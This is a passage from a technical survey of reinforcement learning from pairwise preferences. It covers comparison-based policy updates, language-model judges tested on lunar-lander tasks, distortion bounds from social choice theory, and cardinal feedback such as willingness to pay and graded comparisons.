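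Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation led to the action with the highest mean in all 20 runs. But in another test, where Yu multiplied all the rewards by 1,000, that method found the best action in 14 of 20 runs, while GRPO and comparisons both found it every time.

### A critic trained on comparisons

Trajectories that start from the same state soon reach different ones. After 100 steps, one simulated lander may hover above its landing pad while another tumbles out of control. The first will probably win the comparison whatever it does next, so the result shows little about how good its next action is.

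Yu deals with this by training a critic $V$, a network that scores states. The critic learns from the same comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss, where a tie counts as half a win for each side. The algorithm then subtracts the result that the critic predicts from the two states alone:

$$\tilde{A}^i_t = \text{average over } j \text{ of } \Big[ c^{ij}_t - \big(2\sigma(V(s^i_t) - V(s^j_t)) - 1\big) \Big].$$

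If the critic gives the hovering lander a 90% chance of winning, the predicted result is 0.8. A win adds 0.2 to the advantage, and a loss subtracts 1.8.

Because the prediction doesn't depend on the action at time $t$, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. A good critic reduces the noise in the updates, but a bad one may increase it. A wrong Bradley-Terry model therefore does less harm here than in a reward model, where it can change what the agent aims for. The critic must be trained only on earlier batches of data, because training it on the current comparisons first would make its prediction depend on the action at time $t$.

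The algorithm also has to keep using the observed comparisons. In one variant, Yu computed the advantages only from a learned model of action values. On a simulated running robot, that variant learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse, even though the model still predicted comparisons with about 67% accuracy. Yu attributes the decline to the agent exploiting the model's errors about actions.

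### Experiments with known rewards

Yu tested the method on six simulated tasks. In most experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the task's true rewards, which the learning algorithm couldn't see. Each group had eight trajectories, and most results are averages over ten runs. Yu wrote down the tests and decision rules for the main claims before running them.

The table shows final returns on four tasks. HalfCheetah is a running robot, Hopper a one-legged hopping robot and LunarLander a spacecraft that has to land on a pad. GRPO used the true rewards-to-go at each step, and the reward model learned from the same comparisons as Yu's method:

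| Task | Comparisons | Comparisons with critic | GRPO, true rewards | Reward model | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 1,622 | 2,371 | 1,310 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,914 | 1,827 | 2,564 |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 252 | 205 | 102 |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −129 | −208 | −126 |

Replacing numbers with comparisons did not make results significantly worse than GRPO's on any of these tasks. But the runs varied so much that Yu could establish equivalence, within 10%, only on LunarLander. The critic improved results significantly on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper.

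Assigning credit to separate steps mattered far more than having numerical rewards. In a smaller test on HalfCheetah with five runs, comparing whole trajectories gave a final score of −39, while comparing what followed each step gave 1,094. GRPO with true rewards scored 2 with whole trajectories and 1,123 with separate steps.

The reward model did significantly worse only on LunarLander, where the best-fitting rewards for single steps explained about 70% of the comparisons. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the best-fitting rewards explained 99% or more, and fitting a reward model did no significant harm. The SPO results come from Yu's version, which uses a different learning algorithm from the original on the robot tasks, so the original method may perform better or worse than these results.

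On HalfCheetah, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, scored 4,488 with the true rewards, about twice the best result for Yu's method. In an early test with three runs per setting, learning from comparisons seemed less sensitive to the engineer's choice of settings. With ten runs, this held on LunarLander, but PPO was less sensitive on Acrobot, and Yu dropped the claim.

### Language models as judges

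A program that knows the true rewards compares perfectly. To see how well a real judge does, Yu gave two language models 2,046 written descriptions of what a lander did from some moment on. The models scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs, or ranked all the descriptions from the same moment. Yu then checked how often the resulting order agreed with the true rewards, counting ties as half right:

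| Judge | Scoring each | Ranking the group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Comparisons and rankings were 7 to 10 points more accurate than scores. About half of the pairs had equal scores, partly because Flash, the stronger model, gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. Ties don't explain the whole gap, because Flash's scores put about 61% of the pairs without ties in the right order.

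Some of the judges' apparent errors reflected a difference between their instructions and the true rewards. When one lander came to rest and another ran out of time, the judges agreed with the true rewards only 62% to 66% of the time. In three quarters of those timeouts, the lander was standing still on both legs, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions were to look for a gentle landing and did not include that rule.

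Yu then trained agents on a language model's comparisons alone. The lander now had to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement missing from the original reward. Before training, the language model preferred the left landing in 98% of relevant pairs. In the first attempt, every agent still crashed in every episode. New agents crash almost all the time, so the language model mostly had to compare crashes, and the descriptions left out the speeds that would have distinguished a near-landing from a violent impact.

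With speeds and leg contact added, the agents learned the requirement in all five runs:

| Training signal | Landed | Share of non-crash endings on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, PPO | 81% | 52% |
| Perfect comparisons every 20 steps | 92% | 80% |
| Language model's comparisons every 20 steps | 27% | 99% |

But they landed much less often than agents trained on perfect comparisons, and they fell short of the 80% landing rate that Yu required to extend the experiment. When two crashes were nearly equal in value, the judge ranked them correctly only 53% of the time.

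### When preferences are no harder than rewards

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin ask when an existing algorithm that learns from rewards can solve a problem in which people give only preferences.

If the chance of preferring one trajectory depends on the difference in reward through a known curve, such as Bradley-Terry, a small program can stand between the person and the algorithm. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and one fixed reference trajectory:

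1. The learning algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory.
2. The program checks whether the reward functions in its set nearly agree on how much better or worse this trajectory is than the reference.
3. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
4. If they don't, it has people compare the two trajectories repeatedly and converts the share of wins into a difference in reward. The program then removes the reward functions that don't fit.

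Wang, Liu and Jin prove that an algorithm that tolerates small reward errors needs no more experience of the environment with this program than with true rewards. The number of comparisons needed depends on how complex the reward function can be and how accurate the policy must be. The group update, by contrast, needs new comparisons for every new batch of behaviour.

The guarantee requires the curve's slope to be at least some positive $\alpha$ over all possible differences in return, and the bound on the number of comparisons grows with $1/\alpha^2$. For Bradley-Terry, the slope is 0.25 where two trajectories are equally good but 0.0066 where their returns differ by 5. Allowing differences that large makes $1/\alpha^2$ about 1,400 times larger than it would be at a slope of 0.25, because the size of a gap is hard to estimate from nearly unanimous answers.

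We also have to know the curve, because different curves can fit the same preference rates but imply different choices about a gamble, as they did for the parcels.

When no reward function explains the preferences, for instance because they are cyclic, Wang, Liu and Jin look for a von Neumann winner. They turn the problem into a game in which two players act in separate copies of the environment, and the player whose trajectory the person prefers wins. An equilibrium strategy in this game is a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

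If only the final state matters, the players can use existing algorithms for rewards that may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. After each pair of episodes, the person compares the two final states, and the player whose state is preferred receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. For small environments, the guarantee requires more episodes than a standard guarantee for known rewards, by a factor of roughly the number of states. If preferences depend on whole trajectories, the players need a more complicated algorithm that also learns models of the environment and the preferences.

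If a reward function explains the preferences and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy. In a stochastic environment, the game has the same limitation as Yu's update.

### Choosing pairs and handling errors

With long trajectories, it is better to compare every pair at a few steps than a few pairs at every step. On HalfCheetah, Yu compared all pairs at every tenth step, which used about 10% of the possible labels and kept 99% of the final return. Pairing each trajectory with one random opponent at every step used about 15% of the labels but kept only 81%. A single comparison gives a very noisy advantage of either 1 or −1, while the reward-to-go changes little over ten steps. The version with a critic needed more labels and kept only 77% when it compared all pairs at every tenth step. On LunarLander, using fewer labels in any of these ways barely reduced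 the return.

Comparing trajectories at only 10% of steps still takes many labels. Eight trajectories make 28 pairs, or 3.5 labels per step of experience, so three million steps on HalfCheetah need about 10.5 million labels if every step is compared and about one million if every tenth step is. Christiano and colleagues used only 700 human answers per robotics task, because a reward model can apply old answers to new behaviour. Comparing at every few steps is therefore practical only if a program or a language model supplies the labels. A language model can rank all eight trajectories in one call, which gives all 28 labels. The engineer also needs a simulator that can restart from the same state, or a task like answering a prompt, where repeating the start is easy.

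If labels are scarce, an engineer can first fit a reward model and test it on held-out comparisons. The reward model is a reasonable choice if its rewards for single steps predict nearly all of those comparisons. If they predict only 70%, as on LunarLander, updating the policy directly from comparisons is likely to work better.

How much harm wrong labels do depends on where they occur. Yu made about a quarter of the labels on LunarLander wrong in different ways:

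| Errors | Final return without critic | Final return with critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| At random, whatever the gap | 70 | 259 |
| Mostly between nearly equal trajectories | 258 | 261 |
| From favouring the trajectory shown first | 250 | 263 |

If a judge reverses a quarter of all labels at random, the average signal shrinks by half but the noise doesn't. Errors in comparing nearly equal trajectories leave the clear comparisons intact. A preference for whichever trajectory comes first cancels out on average if the order doesn't depend on what the agent did, so the engineer should randomise the order or ask for each comparison in both orders. The critic protected against random errors on LunarLander, but Yu found no significant benefit from it for the other types of error.

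A judge's errors in comparing nearly equal attempts are no longer harmless when almost every pair is nearly equal, as the crashing landers showed. Before training, an engineer should therefore test the judge on the kind of poor attempts a new agent will produce. These results also don't cover a judge that consistently favours an irrelevant feature. Such a bias changes the ranking itself. If the judge favours length, for example, the agent will learn to produce longer answers.

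## Estimating how much is lost when only rankings are seen

Even when people compare replies without error, a training method may be unable to pick the best model from their comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove this, and we can illustrate their argument with two developers choosing between two chatbots that differ on two prompts. The developers agree that the first chatbot gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better poem. But one developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers the first chatbot, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers the second.

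If each developer labels every pair of replies, their datasets are identical. A method that uses only these labels therefore produces the same chatbot for both, and one developer gets the chatbot she likes less. More labels don't help, because the two datasets stay identical. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always select the most preferred model that training could produce.

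The argument assumes that training must trade off better replies to one prompt against better replies to the other. If training could produce a third chatbot with the better reply to both prompts, both developers would prefer it, and their labels would be enough to find it. To see whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

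They take this as evidence that training makes trade-offs without any data on how to make them. But the observation is weaker than the theorem. A higher loss on a prompt means that the policy favours the reply labelled as better over the other reply less than it did before. Some of those labels may be wrong, and ordinary noise in training can also raise the loss on prompts the model hasn't seen. The figure also doesn't show whether the developer would have preferred a different balance.

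### Distortion

The theorem establishes that a method will sometimes choose the wrong model, but not how much worse that model is. Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many preferences into one decision, measure the loss by distortion. This is the best achievable expected utility divided by what a method that sees only rankings achieves in the worst case:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{u}\; \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}.$$

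Here $U$ is expected utility, and the outer maximum is over every utility function $u$ that fits the rankings. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means the method may get only half of the highest possible expected utility.

The parcels provide a small example. Let C (no parcel) be worth 0 and A (same day) be worth 1, so that B (a day late) is worth $p$. The agent has to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, and knows only the ranking:

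| Method | Ratio if $p$ is close to 0 | Ratio if $p$ is close to 1 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take B | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited |
| Always gamble | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamble two thirds of the time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No other mixture has a distortion below 1.5 when the engineer knows nothing about $p$. If the engineer knows that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 2/3, the values on our two scales, gambling four ninths of the time lowers the distortion to 1.125.

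Distortion also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If we add 1 to all three utilities, the distortion of always gambling falls from 2 to 1.33, even though the person would make the same choices. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero by convention, usually by restricting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 and sometimes by also requiring the utilities of all the options to add up to 1.

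### A strategy that is never the best

Zhao and colleagues apply distortion to language models. In their first example, a model has three strategies for answering queries but cannot tell three queries apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. The example works for a range of utilities, including these:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
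| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that uses only ranks. On each query, it gives two points to the best strategy, one to the next and none to the worst. It picks the first strategy, although the third has 35% more utility. The third is never the best, but it is always nearly as good as the best.

Standard reward modelling behaves like this rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their Borda scores, where a reply's score is its chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn candidate. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reply's reward, so a reply that wins more often has a higher reward. The proof assumes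 unlimited data and a separate reward for each reply, so a real network will only approximate the result.

Engineers sometimes replace the answers about each pair with the majority answer before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks replies by how many other replies they beat by majority vote. The first strategy also wins under this rule in the example, since it beats each of the others on two queries out of three.

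Choosing the third strategy instead wouldn't be safe either. If it had a utility of 0.1 on every query, the rankings would be the same, but its total would be 0.3, compared with 2 for the first. The third strategy is the best choice only if its utility on each query is above two thirds. The Borda count in effect gives it a utility of one half, because it scores second place midway between first and last.

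If the model could recognise the third query, the rankings would be enough, because the model could use the second strategy for that query and the first strategy for the others, for a total of 3.

### A bound that grows with the number of strategies

Zhao and colleagues prove that every method based on rankings has this problem. They describe a pretrained language model as a set of strategies and a router, which sorts queries into internal categories and chooses a strategy for each category, possibly at random. Further training can improve the router but cannot add strategies. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons of any two strategies on any query, all answered correctly.

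Under these conditions, for any pretrained model and any method, some utility function makes the distortion at least a constant times the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if utilities are never negative and sum to 1 on each query. The theorem assumes that possible queries far outnumber both strategies and internal categories, and that the range of routers the model can learn is also limited compared with the number of queries.

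The proof constructs a bad utility function. With 100 strategies it goes roughly like this:

1. Divide the queries at random into ten groups. Because there are so many queries, some division spreads every group about evenly over the internal categories, whichever router the model learns.
2. Let the queries in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, those in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on, with the remaining strategies in a fixed order. The method trains the model on these rankings.
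3. In any category, the trained model must use at least one of the first ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. Suppose this is strategy 7.
4. Now choose the utilities. For queries from group 7 in this category, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. For all other queries in the category, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

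The trained model then has an average utility of at most about

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019.$$

Always using strategy 7 would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is nearly six times as much.

The utilities in this proof depend on what the method has already done, so the bound rules out a guarantee but gives little information about the typical loss. In the bad case, utility depends entirely on the choice of strategy for one tenth of the queries and hardly at all for the rest, and the model can't tell which are which. Dangerous medical questions mixed with requests for small edits could differ this much in what is at stake, but a language model can usually tell them apart. The general version of the bound shrinks to a constant as the number of internal categories approaches the number of queries.

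### Noise that reveals only ratios

Noisy answers can reveal how large the differences are, as we saw, but this depends on the form of the noise. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley-Terry model with linear scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j}.$$

If strategies win comparisons in proportion to their utilities, a strategy worth 0.8 beats one worth 0.2 in 80% of comparisons, and a strategy worth 0.08 beats one worth 0.02 just as often. The comparisons therefore determine the ratio between two utilities on the same query, but not how much the query matters. The score here is the logarithm of the utility, so the undetermined constant in each query's scores becomes an undetermined multiplier on all the utilities for that query.

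With this noise, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies, which is faster than the square root in the noiseless theorem, even though the method now has more information. The growth is faster because the second proof does not require utilities to add up to 1 on each query, so some queries can matter far more than others.

This is consistent with the result of Wang, Liu and Jin, who assume that choice rates depend on differences in utility through a known curve. An engineer would have to know which assumption describes her labellers, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such noise models are mostly impossible to verify.

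### Backtracking as a test case

Zhao and colleagues think this problem helps explain why training on human preferences has improved reasoning less than safety or instruction following. Reasoning models often backtrack, returning to an earlier step to check or redo it. Like the third strategy in the example, backtracking has a small drawback on every question but prevents failure on some. A model that backtracked only when necessary could avoid the drawback, but this seems to be difficult. The researchers examined the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to ten questions and found that most of the backtracking was unnecessary.

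To find out whether labellers would reward backtracking, they took 50 questions from each of two collections, MATH and LiveBench, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash generate ten answers to each. They then paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro played the part of the human annotator. It received either standard instructions, which discourage long or rambling answers, or a minimal request to pick the better solution:

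| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench: direct / backtracking | MATH: direct / backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Standard | 52% / 41% | 78% / 22% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Minimal | 70% / 30% | 94% / 6% |
| Shortest of each | Standard | 56% / 44% | 72% / 28% |
| Shortest of each | Minimal | 70% / 30% | 78% / 22% |

The simulated annotator preferred the direct answer in every setting. The preference was at least as strong under the minimal instructions on both LiveBench and MATH, so the warning against rambling doesn't explain it. It also remained when the researchers compared the shortest answers of each type, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

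The samples are small, however. All the LiveBench percentages are consistent with a total of 27 pairs. If that is the total, the result in the first row is 14 answers against 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for MATH are clearer.

The choice of pairs limits the study more than its size does. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the study left out the questions on which backtracking prevents an error, where an annotator would have the best reason to prefer it. The results support the claim that backtracking loses comparisons when it turns out to be unnecessary. To test the rest of the theory, someone would have to train a model on preferences over all the answers, including wrong ones, and check whether it backtracks too little. A person should also annotate at least part of the data.

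### When people disagree

The work described so far uses a single utility function for all the queries, so information is lost even if everyone agrees. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the loss that arises when people want different things. Each user has her own utility between 0 and 1 for every reply. She compares one pair of replies and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$ (the Bradley-Terry model), where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The alignment method pools all the users' answers and tries to maximise average utility.

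Gölz and colleagues prove that, when there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

| $\beta$ | How often a user chooses a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The bound gets worse as people become more reliable, because their mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they feel.

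Their proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. With $\beta = 5$, suppose that one reply is worth 1 to about 20% of users and 0 to everyone else. Every other reply is worth 0 to this minority and 0.1 to the majority. The special reply has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. Yet any reply wins half of its comparisons with any other. The minority almost always chooses the special reply, the majority chooses the alternative 62% of the time, and the two effects cancel. A method can then only guess which reply is the special one. (Making the majority's preference even weaker brings the ratio of 2.5 up to the bound.)

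This happens because the logistic curve is steepest where two options are nearly equal. A gap of 0.1 in utility raises the choice rate 12 percentage points above one half. A gap ten times as large raises it by 49 points, only about four times as much. Weak preferences therefore influence the pooled answers more than their size justifies.

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy towards the von Neumann winner, achieves the lowest possible distortion. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

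$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\beta}.$$

Here $U$ is average utility across users, 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and $\ell$ is the curve's average slope between 0 and $\beta$. If $\pi$ is the von Neumann winner and $\pi'$ is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero. The average utility of $\pi'$ is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times that of $\pi$. This factor equals the lower bound.

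Although the von Neumann winner ignores how much better one outcome is than another, no other method has a better guarantee in this setting. If each user gives several comparisons, a method might learn more from the patterns in her answers, and the lower bound then applies only to methods that give little probability to a reply that loses to every other reply.

Fitting one reward model to everybody gives a distortion of at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, twice the optimum, even with no limit on how far the policy can move from its reference. If the policy has to stay close to the reference, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, users mostly compare replies with a popular one that the policy can hardly ever produce. The fitted rewards predict those comparisons well but rank the two replies that the policy can produce in the wrong order.

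Oko and colleagues dispute this verdict in a 2026 reply whose title calls reinforcement learning from human feedback "a decent utilitarian aligner."

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) relaxes the assumption that everyone receives the same distribution of replies. Suppose half of the users give two replies utilities of 1 and 0, and the other half give them 0 and 1. Any fixed choice has an average utility of 0.5, but choosing by each user's type can raise the average to 1. The paper presents an algorithm that meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues for many overlapping groups at once, apart from sampling error. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply and the policy is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

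Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion using people's real ratings of four coffees as utilities, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for their algorithm, or losses of roughly 22% and 7% of the achievable utility, respectively. This suggests that ordinary losses can be far smaller than the worst cases, although four coffees are a much easier problem than open-ended conversation.

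### Is there a true utility to lose?

All these figures compare a method with the highest achievable utility, so they depend on the assumption that each reply has a true utility. Zhao and colleagues state this assumption and add that one can't discuss what is optimal without it. Someone who thinks that preferences are purely ordinal will object that no such quantity exists. In her view, the scales (3, 2, 0) and (5, 2, 0) represent the same ranking, so a ratio that differs between them measures nothing.

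Whitfill and Slocum's theorem still holds under this objection because it doesn't rely on utilities. The two developers rank the chatbots in opposite orders, and nobody can work out either ranking from the labels. An ordinalist can accept that one developer gets the chatbot she likes less, while denying that a number can measure how much less she likes it.

The usual reply is that people's choices between lotteries determine such numbers. A chatbot is a set of lotteries, one over the possible replies to each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that if a developer's preferences over chatbots meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, she ranks the chatbots by the sum of their expected rewards across prompts. These rewards are unique except for a positive multiplier shared by all prompts and an added constant for each prompt.

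Differences in reward are therefore comparable from one prompt to another. If the developer is indifferent between correcting a spelling error for certain and a 0.2% chance of correcting a dangerous medical error on another prompt, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much to her. But the constants are still arbitrary, so we don't have the zero point needed to calculate distortion. We can infer from her choices that one mistake in training is ten times as bad for her as another, but not that a method achieves half of the possible utility.

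The ordinalist can still raise the older objection that choices between lotteries may reflect attitudes to risk. A person who is indifferent between a late parcel and an 80% chance of a same-day one may value the late parcel at 0.8, or may value it at 0.5 and dislike gambling. Both explanations lead to the same choice for a single order, so an engineer needn't decide between them.

A value estimated from single gambles can mislead when the agent makes the same choice many times. A supplier that delivers 60% of parcels the same day and loses the rest will turn 1,000 orders into about 600 same-day parcels. That is worse than 1,000 late parcels if a late parcel is worth 0.8 times as much as a same-day one (600 against 800), but better if it is worth 0.5 times as much (600 against 500). An engineer who takes the figure of 0.8 from single gambles may make the agent avoid risks that largely even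 out over many orders.

Lottery choices give each person's utilities a scale, but those scales have no common unit, so averaging over people needs a further assumption. Gölz and colleagues assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same $\beta$. If users differ in how carefully they answer, a careful user with mild preferences will look like a careless one with strong preferences.

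## Measuring strength of preference directly

An engineer who needs to know how much better one option is than another can ask people. The standard gamble does this with lotteries, but few people can picture a lottery over long chatbot replies. The engineer can instead ask people to express the strength of their preference as a sum of money, a grade or a few numerical values, or record how long they take to choose.

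### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum showed each labeller two replies to a prompt and asked which was better. The labeller then entered the most she would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one.

In a dataset of comparisons, correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling error each count as one win, but a developer would presumably pay far more for the first.

To train a reward model on payments, an engineer minimises the squared error

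$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \big( r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) - w \big)^2,$$

where $w$ is the payment for getting $y^+$ instead of $y^-$. This loss doesn't infer the size of a gap from how often people make mistakes, so even a single answer about a pair is informative. Whitfill and Slocum also give a version of DPO, which they call cardinal DPO. It resembles IPO, but each pair's target depends on the payment instead of being the same for all pairs.

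They prove that with enough data to cover all prompts and replies, maximising the average fitted reward selects the model the developer likes best among those that training can produce. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because two developers who weigh medical answers and poems differently would state different amounts.

### Is every dollar worth the same?

The proof assumes that the developer's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to her no matter how many she has already spent, which economists call quasi-linear utility. Whitfill and Slocum don't test this assumption, and it can fail when payments are large compared with a person's budget.

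Suppose a customer has $100 and cares about proportional changes in her money, so that falling from $100 to $80 is as bad for her as falling from $80 to $64. Getting a late parcel (B) instead of none (C) is worth as much to her as a same-day parcel (A) instead of a late one, and she would pay $20 for either improvement. She would pay $36, not $40, for the whole improvement from C to A. An engineer who divides 20 by 36 puts B at 0.56 of the way from C to A, although it is halfway. If she had $10,000 and still paid $20 for either improvement, she would pay $39.96 for the whole improvement, and the error would almost disappear.

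The amount people would pay is probably a fair measure of how strongly they prefer small improvements to everyday replies. It is less reliable for the most serious errors, because nobody can pay more than they have, so payments may understate the differences that matter most.

A designer can check whether a person's payments are consistent by asking about three options. The amounts the person would pay to move from C to B and from B to A should add up to the amount they would pay to move from C to A. Even if they do, the amounts may not predict choices between gambles, which also depend on the person's attitude to risk.

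The payments in this study were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite economic experiments that found little difference between hypothetical and real payments. If people exaggerate every amount by the same factor, this only multiplies all rewards by a positive constant, which does no harm, but exaggerating more for some kinds of improvement than for others would distort the rewards.

### What the payments improved

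The dataset contains over 25,000 judgments from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. They estimated that stating an amount made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer. One labeller gave a value of 6.34 to a pair in which the better reply answered a question about data structures and the other was just an error code. In another pair, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" accurately but one was more formal, and the value was 0.13.

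Some labellers use larger numbers than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but it can also remove real differences in importance, because no two labellers judged the same training pair. A labeller who happened to receive several dangerous medical errors would give widely spread amounts, and the division would shrink them.

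On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO predicted payments with 55.92% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. The payments therefore contain a learnable pattern that Bradley-Terry gaps don't reproduce. But only cardinal DPO was trained to predict payments, so this result doesn't show that it produces a better chatbot.

A more direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, which allowed labellers to say which model they preferred overall. Each training method then chose how to mix the two models, and succeeded if it gave more weight to one that the labeller liked at least as much as the other. In a separate experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the full dataset. The table combines the results:

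| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred model (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Ranks held-out pairs correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

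The test with two models is the best evidence for the method, and its difference of seven percentage points is statistically significant. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one because its early results were promising, so they may have overestimated the effect.

The results of full training are weaker. They fit the claim that payments make training concentrate more on important differences and less on style, but both methods ranked held-out pairs little better than chance. The results also depended heavily on $\lambda$, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 0.1, cardinal DPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, both ranked only 34% correctly. The two methods scored about the same on a general knowledge test.

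In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact gaps as labels, cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. After 2,000 training steps, it was already ahead of where DPO was after 14,000. This shows how much accurate numbers could help, but the numbers people give contain errors.

### Graded comparisons

Many datasets already record whether one reply is "slightly better" or "much better" than another. These grades are ordered categories, so they don't show whether "much better" is twice or ten times as large a difference as "slightly better".

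Engineers have often chosen the distances themselves. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing this. The developers of the Llama 2 language model required larger score gaps for stronger grades, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A second method multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1. A third treats the four grades as choice rates of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which on the logistic curve makes the gap for the strongest grade 4.8 times the gap for the weakest.

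Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories. The model learns a reward for each reply and also thresholds $\theta_k$ that separate the grades. If $s$ is the reward gap between two replies, the chance of grade $k$ or a lower one is

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\theta_k - s).$$

Suppose there are five grades with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3:

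| Reward gap | Much better | Slightly better | About equal | Slightly worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 38% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 27% | 46% | 22% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

A person would call A "much better" than B 12% of the time on the (3, 2, 0) scale and 50% of the time on the (5, 2, 0) scale. Training finds the rewards and thresholds that make the observed grades most probable.

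The distances still depend on the logistic curve, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If people applied the thresholds without error, gaps of 4 and 40 would both get "much better" every time. But even error-free grades can give information that a ranking of states cannot. If a person grades B "much better" than C and A only "slightly better" than B, and uses the words the same way for both pairs, then the gap from B to C is larger than the gap from A to B, so $p$ is above one half.

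Training may have no finite best solution, as happens in the Bradley-Terry model when answers are unanimous, so this model also needs a penalty, applied to the thresholds.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on each of two datasets with seven grades and tested them on two benchmarks, which gave 12 comparisons with three older methods. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds for "better" and "worse", beat all three in seven of the 12. The benchmarks only test whether the better reply gets the higher score, so they don't measure whether the gaps between scores are right.

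Predicting grades is a more direct test. On 448 held-out pairs, the new method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to reward models trained with the older methods, the best results were 16.1% for exact grades and 48.7% for within one grade.

They also report that the average score gap in wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87% compared with standard Bradley-Terry. But two reward models can use different units, so part of this fall may come from smaller scores overall. The number of wrongly ranked pairs, which doesn't depend on the unit, fell by 35%.

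### A few values added to many rankings

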